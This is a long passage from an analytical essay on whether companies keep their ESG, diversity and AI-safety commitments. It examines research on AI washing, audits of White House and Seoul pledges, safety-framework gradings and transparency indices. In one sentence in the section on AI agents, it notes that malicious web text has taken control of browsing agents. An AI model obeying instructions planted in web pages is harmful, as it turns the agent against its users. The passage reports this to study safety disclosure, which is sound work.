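Refinitiv and Sustainalytics both rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and many investors use these ratings to choose shares. Companies with a positive gap scored about 12% higher than the others with Refinitiv, but only about 2% higher with Sustainalytics. The two differences in fund ownership are small in money terms, with the larger equal to about $580,000 of shares in a company worth $1 billion.

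Sorting companies separately by talk and by diversity was more informative, because it showed that overall ratings rose with talk and had no visible relation to diversity. Raters rely heavily on what companies disclose, and in this case they could not easily check it. This is some of the best evidence that talk alone can improve a company's reputation. When talk and conduct are almost unrelated, the gap between them has a correlation of about 0.7 with talk, so a link between ratings and the gap may simply be a link between ratings and talk.

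The penalties look like the strongest evidence of bad conduct because a regulator imposed them, but the difference is modest in absolute terms. With a base rate of around 2%, odds 38% higher amount to less than one extra penalty per hundred companies a year. The result may also be partly circular, because the dictionary picks up any mention of diversity or discrimination, whether or not the company is promising anything. Only about 15% of the sentences it found concerned workplace culture and equity, while about 36% concerned corporate governance, mostly board membership, and 18% concerned employment law. At companies with a positive gap, employment law's share of diversity talk was about 8 percentage points higher, which Baker and colleagues think probably reflects attempts to limit the damage from violations. Violations can therefore increase a company's diversity talk, because a company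 that has been in trouble over discrimination has more to write about discrimination law.

Baker and colleagues also tested the most charitable reading, that the large gaps came from aspirational talk. If so, the companies' workforces should have become more diverse afterwards. Among companies that started with equal diversity, those with a positive gap were slightly less diverse a year later, by 0.07 percentage points overall and 0.7 points among junior staff. After three years, the difference among junior staff had grown to 1.4 points, but the overall difference was no longer detectable. When the researchers calculated separate gaps for gender and ethnicity, they found no detectable link with the later share of women or non-white employees. None of these versions of the test supports the idea that talk came before improvement. The evidence that it came before a decline is weaker, because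 the results differ between versions.

These companies would have been hard to identify from their wording. When Baker and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the vagueness of the diversity sentences from 0 to 100, companies with a positive gap scored only 0.8 points higher than the others.

Baker and colleagues report in a footnote that many of their findings disappear when they compare each company with itself in other years instead of with other companies. This is their most important result for the question of whether commitments change conduct. They consider it unsurprising, since a company's gap between words and conduct changes little from one year to the next (the correlation is 0.79) and mainly distinguishes one company from another. But companies with different gaps also differ in many other ways. Those with a positive gap were typically about twice as large by market value, and large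 companies have more lawyers to write disclosures and more employees who might complain. Adjusting for size helps only if the adjustment is right. Baker and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they cannot be certain that any particular company they flagged misreports its commitment.

### Signatories and non-signatories

Signed public statements identify commitments more directly than word counts do, because they give researchers a list of names and a date. Researchers can then compare the signatories with other companies.

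The Principles for Responsible Investment, launched in 2006 with United Nations support, commit investors to considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues in choosing and managing investments. In *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (2022), Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues tested whether signatories held portfolios of companies with better ESG ratings. Outside the United States, they did. American signatories' portfolios were at best no better than non-signatories', and were worse among signatories that had joined late, had recently performed poorly or served retail customers. Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon compared American mutual funds before and after their managers signed. The funds attracted more money, but their ESG scores did not improve.

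The text of the principles is the same everywhere, so the wording can't explain the better portfolios outside the United States. Investors there may have faced more demanding clients, or those that signed may already have invested differently. Measuring conduct by the average ESG rating of the companies in a portfolio also has a weakness. If companies earn higher ratings for talk, as they did for diversity, an investor could improve its score by buying shares in companies that write well about their values.

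One method is to compare a firm's commitments with its record of legal violations. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement in which 181 of them committed to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, by Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, compared the signatories' companies with others in the same industries. The signatories' companies had broken environmental and labour laws more often and paid more in penalties.

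This is evidence against treating a signature as a sign of good character, but it does not show whether signing affected how companies behaved. To find that out, researchers would have to compare each company's violations before and after August 2019, then compare the change with the change at similar companies that did not sign. Violation counts also depend on inspections. Inspectors have more to find at a manufacturer with 200 sites than at one with 5, and most of the signatories were very large.

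### What could count as conduct in AI?

No regulator counts how often companies break their AI principles, so researchers use other evidence. The main types differ in how directly they measure the behaviour a company promised.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and hiring | The company is investing in AI | A company can invest heavily in a harmful product |
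| Published research on responsible AI | Its staff study the harms of AI | The research may never reach the products |
| Documented controls, such as audits and certificates | It has procedures for managing risk | The company often supplies the documents, and the procedures may not work |
| Fines and court rulings | An authority found that it broke the law | Much of what companies promise goes beyond the law |
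| AI incidents | A product caused harm or nearly did | Widely used products have more incidents, and reporting is uneven |

The first three are evidence of action, and the last two are closer to outcomes. Means-ends decoupling would appear in the data as a company doing well on one kind and badly on the other.

Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of published research, *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*. They started with 1,771 companies that held AI patents and collected the roughly 680,000 peer-reviewed papers those companies published from 2010 to 2022. They then used a classifier to separate papers on responsible AI, meaning the ethical and social implications of AI, from conventional AI papers and all other papers. Of the 519 companies that published any AI research, 34.5% published at least one paper on responsible AI.

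Among the 100 companies and 100 universities with the most AI papers, the companies also published fewer responsible AI papers relative to their conventional AI research. Ahmed and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison using keywords suggested by experts and then a large language model. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, publishing responsible AI papers at rates similar to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers at the three leading responsible AI conferences had at least one author from industry. Companies wrote more about making models explainable and less about human rights or the environment.

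Some of the study's other contrasts are less striking than they look. More than 250 companies had papers at each of ten conventional AI conferences, compared with 33, 28 and 6 at the three responsible AI conferences. But the ten conventional conferences together published about 75 times as many papers, so companies had far more chances to appear. The trend in industry authorship is more informative. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with an industry author rose from 29% to 37% at the conventional conferences and stayed between 20% and 23% at the responsible AI conferences.

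To see whether the research reached products, Ahmed and colleagues looked at which papers US patents cited. They found 88 responsible AI papers from industry, compared with 7,532 conventional AI papers, partly because companies had published far fewer responsible AI papers. Patents are also a poor measure of ethical conduct, because a company can delay a product, decide not to sell it to a certain customer, or run a fairness test before each release without producing a patent.

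It is unclear whether published research counts as something a company says or something it does. Ahmed and colleagues treat it as a form of engagement, but they also cite work, some of it their own, suggesting that companies publish on responsible AI partly for their reputation or to influence regulators. A company that publishes papers on fairness but ignores them when it builds products would score well on this measure, while one that does careful work in private or releases research without peer review would score badly. Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles, first appeared without peer review.

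Documented controls come closer to what many AI commitments promise. Ahmed and colleagues report that IBM released a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness, Salesforce set up an ethics office in 2018, and the software company SAP obtained certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charitable arm, has begun to collect what companies disclose about how they govern AI through its AI Company Data Initiative, developed with UNESCO. Researchers can use these disclosures to check whether a company that publishes principles also reports a person responsible for them or a procedure for assessing risks. Because the companies supply the information themselves, it cannot confirm that a procedure is in use, though it can reveal principles for which a company reports no such person or procedure.

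Certification is stronger evidence than a company's own statements because someone outside the company has examined it. But the certificate covers how the company manages AI, while customers may care more about whether the product treats them fairly.

### Checking claims about AI capability

Researchers have made more progress with AI washing, because evidence of how much AI a company uses is easier to find. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025, leaving out finance and information technology. Their measure of talk has two parts. One is the frequency of AI terms in reports and investor presentations. The other is an exaggeration score from 0 to 1, which a model that reads both images and text assigns to the charts. A diagram of a real system with performance figures scores near 0, and a stock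 image beside grand claims scores near 1. Then

talk score = frequency of AI terms × (1 + exaggeration).

The researchers measured conduct by combining the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and data that auditors had accepted as assets, and the share of its payroll that went to all technical research staff, whether or not they worked on AI.

Wen and Guo flagged a company as AI washing if its talk was in the top 30% for its industry and its investment over the next year was below the industry median. In their data, 12.4% of quarterly observations met both conditions, which they treat as an indication of how common the practice is. The thresholds largely determine that figure. If talk and investment were unrelated, 15% of observations (30% × 50%) would meet both conditions. The actual rate is a little lower, so companies that talked a lot were slightly less likely than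 companies overall to invest below the median.

Wen and Guo's main test is more informative than a gap score because it separates differences between companies from changes within each company over time. Companies that talked more about AI later invested somewhat more. But within a given company, an increase in talk predicted no increase in investment, and among companies that had difficulty raising money, it predicted a slight fall. The companies they flagged had also talked more than their peers about blockchain and the metaverse during those earlier booms, without building businesses in either.

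*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) checks individual claims, whereas the previous study scores whole companies. Wen and Guo's program extracts each claim about AI from a company's reports, finds related images and video, and assesses whether they support or contradict it. It then compares the claims with records of patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment. In one example, a manufacturer said that AI inspected products on all 12 of its production lines. The company's video showed a person checking the parts by hand, and the program found no AI patents in the previous two years and no advertisements for AI staff.

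The program's F1 score, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, rose from 0.657 with text alone to 0.818 when it could compare claims with images and video, and to 0.882 when it also had the outside records. In a trial with 14 analysts from Chinese securities regulators, those who received the program's reports found 28 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43% faster.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works. Wen and Guo chose candidate cases for high talk and low investment, and the program then identified them using patents and research spending, which are measures of investment, so it was partly recovering the rule used to select them. Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The rule required talk in the top quarter of the industry and investment in the bottom quarter, yet it produced 21,847 candidates out of 88,412 observations,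 or 24.7%. That could happen only if almost every company that talked a lot was among the lowest investors, which contradicts the other study. Wen and Guo also report that 87.6% of their positive labels matched regulators' findings, but they had 10,972 positive labels and only 1,247 findings, so the figure can't describe the whole dataset.

Both papers measure claims about capability, and a company with excellent engineers and hundreds of patents may still break every principle it has published. Ethical claims therefore need different evidence, but researchers could still check them one at a time, as these papers do. They could compare a promise to test hiring software for bias with dated test results, and a promise not to sell face recognition to the police with public contracts. As with the patents, the evidence should be expensive for a company to fake.

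When Wen and Guo examined the program's mistakes, they found that 41% of the false alarms concerned young companies that had made ambitious claims in good faith but had little yet to show for them. A program that compared ethical commitments with current practice would have the same difficulty with aspirational commitments.

### Why gap scores are noisy

Every measure in these studies contains some error. Revelio's software misclassifies some people's ethnicity, and a diversity word may appear in a sentence about something else. A few such words could move a company far up the ranking for diversity talk, because companies in the lowest fifth averaged less than one diversity term a year and those in the middle fifth averaged about four.

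Subtracting one imperfect measure from another makes the measurement problem worse. A score's reliability is the share of its variation between companies that reflects real differences, and the rest is measurement error. Suppose the talk score has a reliability of 0.8, the conduct score has a reliability of 0.6, and the correlation between them is 0.4. Suppose also that both scores are scaled to have a variance of 1 and that their errors are unrelated.

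- The errors add up: 0.2 from talk and 0.4 from conduct make 0.6.
- The total variance of the gap is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2.
- The reliability of the gap is therefore (1.2 − 0.6) ÷ 1.2 = 0.5.

Half of the variation in the gap is error, although both of the original measures were better than that. In general, if *a* and *b* are the two reliabilities and *r* is the correlation, the reliability of the gap is

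(½(*a* + *b*) − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*).

Subtracting one measure from the other removes what talk and conduct have in common but keeps the errors of both, so the gap becomes less reliable as companies become more honest. If talk followed conduct more closely, with a correlation of 0.6, the same two measures would give a gap with a reliability of only 0.25. With no correlation, which is close to what Baker and colleagues found for diversity, the reliability would be 0.7.

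At a reliability of 0.5, the best estimate of a company's true gap is half its measured gap, so a score of +40 suggests a true gap of about +20. If the scores and errors follow a bell curve, about one in four companies with a positive score has a true gap of zero or less. A journalist who published a list of the companies with positive scores would wrongly accuse about a quarter of them, even if a positive gap were proof of ethics-washing.

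Random error mostly cancels out in averages over tens of thousands of observations, though it tends to make real associations look weaker than they are. Persistent errors do more harm. If a company's factory workers rarely have online profiles, for example, the estimate of its diversity may be wrong in the same direction every year. The measured gap can then look stable and still be wrong.

The conduct score would probably be the weaker of the two for AI. Fines are rare, and most companies have no reported AI incident in a given year, so a single news story could completely change a company's rank. Combining several years or several kinds of evidence would help, if it all concerned the same promise.

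### AI principles and later incidents

The most direct test would check whether companies that published AI principles went on to have fewer AI incidents. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison firm by firm. Bingler and colleagues linked climate talk to later emissions, and Baker and colleagues linked diversity talk to later hiring, but the AI studies measure what firms do only by investment, research papers or patents.

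The closest thing to a comparison of what firms say with what they do is two examples in the study by Ahmed and colleagues. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot on Twitter that began posting harmful messages within a day, and in 2023 Snapchat's chatbot reportedly produced inappropriate content in a conversation involving a minor. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that more engagement with responsible AI research might have helped the companies anticipate such problems. But Microsoft is among the companies that publish the most such research, and its chatbot appeared almost two years before its AI principles did. Two incidents cannot show whether research or principles reduce the risk.

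A proper comparison would need the date each company published its principles, its incidents before and after that date, and incident records for similar companies that published none. It would also need to account for how many people use each company's products. The first companies to publish principles include some of the largest in the world, and a product with a billion users will be in the news more often than one with a million, regardless of what either company has promised.

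## Have AI companies done what they signed up to do?

Pledges to governments are easier to check than companies' own principles, because one checklist can cover every company that signed. In a commitment audit, researchers split a pledge into yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company has done. They look for evidence on each indicator and report the share that the company satisfies. The most detailed audit so far covers the commitments that AI companies made to the White House starting in 2023.

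### Turning a pledge into a checklist

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House document listed eight commitments in three pages and did not specify what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues therefore turned 30 phrases from the text into indicators, each with written criteria for awarding a point.

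The commitment on model weights is a good example. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The signatories promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, and Wang and colleagues drew three indicators from that promise:

- Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment?
- Does it have a program to detect threats from insiders, such as an employee who tries to copy the weights?
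- Does it limit access to staff who need the weights for their work?

Anthropic earned the point for security by describing measures such as two-party controls to protect its weights, and the point for insider threats because its safety framework mentions an insider risk program. It missed the point for access because the framework covers access controls in general, but not for weights specifically. OpenAI earned the points for security and access but had published nothing about insider threats. Salesforce sells customers a service for detecting insider threats, but it earned no points because there was no evidence that it used the service to protect its own AI.

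Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random, at about the rate in the final scores, would have agreed on half. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers reached about 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledge, which commits companies to "protecting children" and "advancing privacy" without specifying how.

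### What the White House audit found

The average company satisfied 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
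| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research the risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The average score for model weights is either 23% or 17%, depending on how Palantir is scored. Palantir is a data-analysis company that, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, did not develop frontier models. Their tables give it all three points by default, which produces the 23% average. Their summary reports 17%, which is the average if Palantir scores zero. No other company earned all three points.

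Default points also explain much of the high score for marking AI-generated content. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, but Wang and colleagues still gave each of them the full four points. Counting Palantir's three points as well, companies received at least 35 of the audit's 256 points for promises that did not apply to them. If those cases are excluded, the average falls from 53% to 50%, and Palantir's score falls from 47% to 30% because half of its points were defaults.

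In the overall average, the commitment on public reporting also counts more than three times as much as the one on rewarding outsiders, because it has seven indicators instead of two. Weighting each commitment equally would change the average by a few points, to 49%, but OpenAI would still come first.

Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies have a commercial reason to do even if they haven't pledged to. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

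### What a zero means, and what a point means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and keep quiet about it, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. The 17% average shows that outsiders cannot check whether most companies keep their promise on weights.

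Companies could also earn a point without doing much. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the rest of a company's conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though it uses end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. It was also hard to see why some companies got credit and others did not. Amazon provides services to companies that use AI to develop drugs, but it got no credit for helping with society's greatest challenges because the services were commercial. Palantir did get that credit, for a partnership in which an energy company uses its software.

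Wang and colleagues left out news reports, so a company could break a promise, have the breach widely reported, and keep its score. The scores measure how well a company documents its compliance. For supporting a charge of ethics-washing, they are most useful for identifying promises that companies have offered the public no evidence of keeping.

The scores are also little evidence of whether the pledge changed anyone's conduct. Wang and colleagues did not separately score the companies' conduct before they signed, and they did not score any company that never signed. Their search covered actions from the start of 2023, up to half a year before the first signatures, and some of the practices they credited are even older. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children by taking part in a task force, and the supporting document dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed.

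Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. These are largely the same finding because six of the seven July signatories belong to the forum. Membership could earn a company two points for sharing information, but that accounts for only about 7 percentage points of the gap between members and other companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices suited the commitments better. If so, the difference is at least partly a selection effect, because the companies readiest to sign were already doing much of what they pledged.

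### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead of a checklist. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The evidence came from company documents, news reports, safety test results, and a survey sent to all nine companies, five of which answered.

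Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores.

Anthropic scored highest, earning a C+ with 2.66 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. (The institute's table gives OpenAI a C and its text a C+, but a C+ is worth 2.3 points, slightly more than OpenAI scored.) Meta received a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

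Expert graders can notice things that a checklist misses. Wang and colleagues gave Meta its point for protecting children, but one of the institute's reviewers called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding against it. An expert can also give more weight to a missing test for biological weapons than to a missing training course for students, while Wang and colleagues made every indicator worth one point.

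However, outsiders cannot check the experts' reasoning as easily. Wang and colleagues published every score with a justification and, where they had found evidence, its source. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the seven disagreed. The reviewers' shared outlook may also have affected the results. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with similar concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, which a company can decline to do without breaking any promise.

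The index should be used carefully in a debate about ethics-washing, mainly because its reviewers judged how safely companies behave by an absolute standard, regardless of what the companies had promised. DeepSeek signed neither the White House commitments nor the 2024 Seoul pledge, so its failing grade may reflect its safety but does not show that it broke a promise.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which finished last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models openly. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so businesses that download the models decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. The company argued that letting "a handful of companies" decide in private what is safe for everyone is also risky, and that the remedy is open models that outsiders can examine. Axios printed no reply from the institute.

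Mistral's objection is fair for some of the indicators. One is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is hardly possible once anyone can download the weights. Reviewers who consider this dangerous will mark down every open model, and Mistral is right that they are then judging a business strategy as well as the company's care.

Yet Mistral failed in five of the six areas and received a D− in the sixth. It could publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, or answer the institute's survey, without changing how it releases its models. Alibaba Cloud also releases model weights, but it received a C− for current harms while Mistral received an F. Mistral had promised to publish a safety framework, so the complaint about the institute's standards does not excuse it on that point.

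### The Seoul deadline

Mistral and 15 other companies made that promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company pledged to publish its framework before the next summit, in France, and to be open about how it was carrying out its commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

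Nine days after the deadline, a group called The Midas Project announced that most of the 16 original signatories had failed to keep every part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them.

Some companies have caught up since then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which has documents from 12 of the 20 signatories. Six companies have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. IBM has summarised how it already governs AI, but has not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute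 found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

These are among the clearest broken promises in the field, because the pledge named a document and a date, and anyone can see that the document is missing. Mistral may have a safety framework that the public cannot read, since it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give one to regulators. That would still not meet the promise it made at Seoul to publish one.

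Besides publishing a framework, the signatories promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six did both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. By that measure, 6 of the 20 signatories had written the central promise into their own rules. The Future of Life Institute reports that four of those six have since weakened their pledges to pause.

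*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same 12 companies' frameworks in far more detail. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

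Those figures compare a young industry's documents with an ideal that Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational, so Anthropic's score does not mean that it kept a third of its promises. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, which is their more practical benchmark. The companies could therefore make much firmer commitments without inventing anything new. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has crossed a threshold like that, so they would struggle to show that it broke its promise.

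Voluntary frameworks are also becoming compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law should make the promises more credible, but it will also make the effect of the Seoul pledge harder to isolate, because a company that publishes a framework now may just be obeying the law.

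### Missing safety reports

When a company promises to publish test results with each new model, outsiders can check for them on the day of release. In its safety framework, xAI committed to sharing the results of its evaluations. Stelling and colleagues note that it then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. A draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, released that August, omitted them. The timing gives outsiders good reason to suspect that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, though it doesn't prove it.

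The White House audit suggests that missing reports were common. A score of zero comes close to showing a broken promise only for public reporting, because the companies had agreed to publish. By the end of 2024, only 5 of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations of their leading model, and only 5 had published adversarial testing results. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had done both.

Even here, some of the other companies have a defence in the wording of the commitments. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. A signatory that never built such a model did not have to report anything, yet Wang and colleagues scored every company on its leading model.

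Reports are rarer still for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as browsing, shopping or writing code with little supervision. Researchers from several universities examined 30 leading agents for the AI Agent Index, using information available up to the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four agents had their own system card, a document describing how the agent behaves and what risks it poses. All four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no data from outside testing for 23.

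About 15% of the index's 1,350 entries were blank, but for agents that browse the web, 64% of the safety entries were blank. Leon Staufer, who led the update, said that developers were much more willing to describe what their agents can do than to show that they are safe, and called this "a weaker form of safety washing".

Most developers of AI agents have not broken a specific promise, because companies usually make their commitments about models. Many publish a safety document for the model underneath an agent but none for the agent itself. Yet an agent can fail in ways that its model alone cannot. For example, malicious text on web pages has taken control of browsing agents (Staufer). A company can therefore keep a promise to test its models without testing the product that customers use.

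### Is transparency declining?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a wider range of disclosures, whether or not companies have promised to make them. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators about how they built their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

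Part of that fall may come from how the researchers measured it. In 2025 they added new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. A blog post summarising the results, *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, lists large drops at companies that had taken part before, including 37 points at Mistral and 29 at Meta. Adding new companies cannot explain those drops, but harder indicators might. To find out whether the companies became more secretive, the researchers would have to score the companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

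The same post gives DeepSeek a score of 32 and Alibaba 26. Both scores are below average, although the two companies publish their models' weights. This weakens Mistral's argument that open models are the check on powerful companies. Outsiders can test a model they have downloaded, but the weights do not show what data the company used or what its own safety tests found.

Effort also affects the scores. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers did considerably better. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the ranking, which the researchers see as a sign that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one. If so, public scores push companies towards average disclosure and give them little reason to go further.

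### Why the audits rank companies differently

The table compares three of the audits. It lists the nine companies that appear in at least two of them, and Mistral.

| Company | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Safety framework, Stelling and colleagues | Overall safety, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
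| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things, so OpenAI can have 83% in one and 33% in the next without contradiction. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues reserved full marks for exemplary practice. The rankings of the eight companies that both teams scored are much more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order.

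Evaluators disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind has done better. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers and AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of each company's framework. Meta's committed it to more specific ways of modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's used more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other two projects also gave credit for safety research and published test results. Meta had therefore written slightly firmer promises, but Google DeepMind had more safety work to show. Someone looking for ethics-washing needs to know both facts, which a single overall grade would hide.

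G42's result needs caution for a different reason. Its framework ranked third with 24%, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write it. The score may be deserved, but G42 probably knew what the examiners were looking for because they had helped with its framework.

Stelling and colleagues ranked Anthropic's framework first, but they scored version 2.2, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has issued five newer versions since February 2026, so the version they scored is no longer in force.

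Agreement among the audits is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be, because all of them depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and the Future of Life Institute borrowed its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI. A large company with a policy team that writes long technical reports will tend to do well in every audit, whether or not its engineers follow the policies. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little, and underrate those that do careful work without describing it. They add that outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent auditing.

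The verdict on a company can depend heavily on the choice of audit. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the transparency index, according to the blog post, but 53% on the White House commitments. It has yet to publish the framework for severe risks that it promised at Seoul.

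## Do commitments hold when keeping them becomes costly?

Audits mostly score companies when their promises are easy to keep. At those times, a company that wants only the reputation behaves much like one that means what it wrote, because either can publish a report or appoint a safety officer without losing a sale. The two are easier to tell apart when a promise conflicts with something the company wants, such as a military contract or the release of its best model.

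Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a company *k*. Let *v* be the value it places on the promised conduct for its own sake, and *p* the penalty for openly breaking its word, such as fines, lost customers or staff who quit. The company keeps the promise if

*k* < *v* + *p*.

If keeping a promise requires almost no sacrifice, almost every company keeps it and outsiders learn nothing. If a company makes a large sacrifice to keep its promise, outsiders learn that its concern for ethics and the pressure on it together outweighed the sacrifice. They do not learn how much of its motivation was concern for ethics, because a company that cares nothing for ethics may still make the sacrifice if its engineers have threatened to leave.

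Companies can usually also revise a promise instead of breaking it. If they lose a smaller amount *m* by revising it, because fewer people notice or object, the promise holds only while *k* < *v* + *m*.

To study a real case, a researcher needs to know the promise's original wording and date, what pressure made it hard to keep, any later wording, and what the company decided. The order matters, as Google's dealings with the Pentagon show.

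### Google and the Pentagon

Google gave up business when it withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, but this was days before it published its AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against the contract and dozens had resigned, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The withdrawal is therefore evidence of a large *p*, but it provides little evidence about whether the principles would hold.

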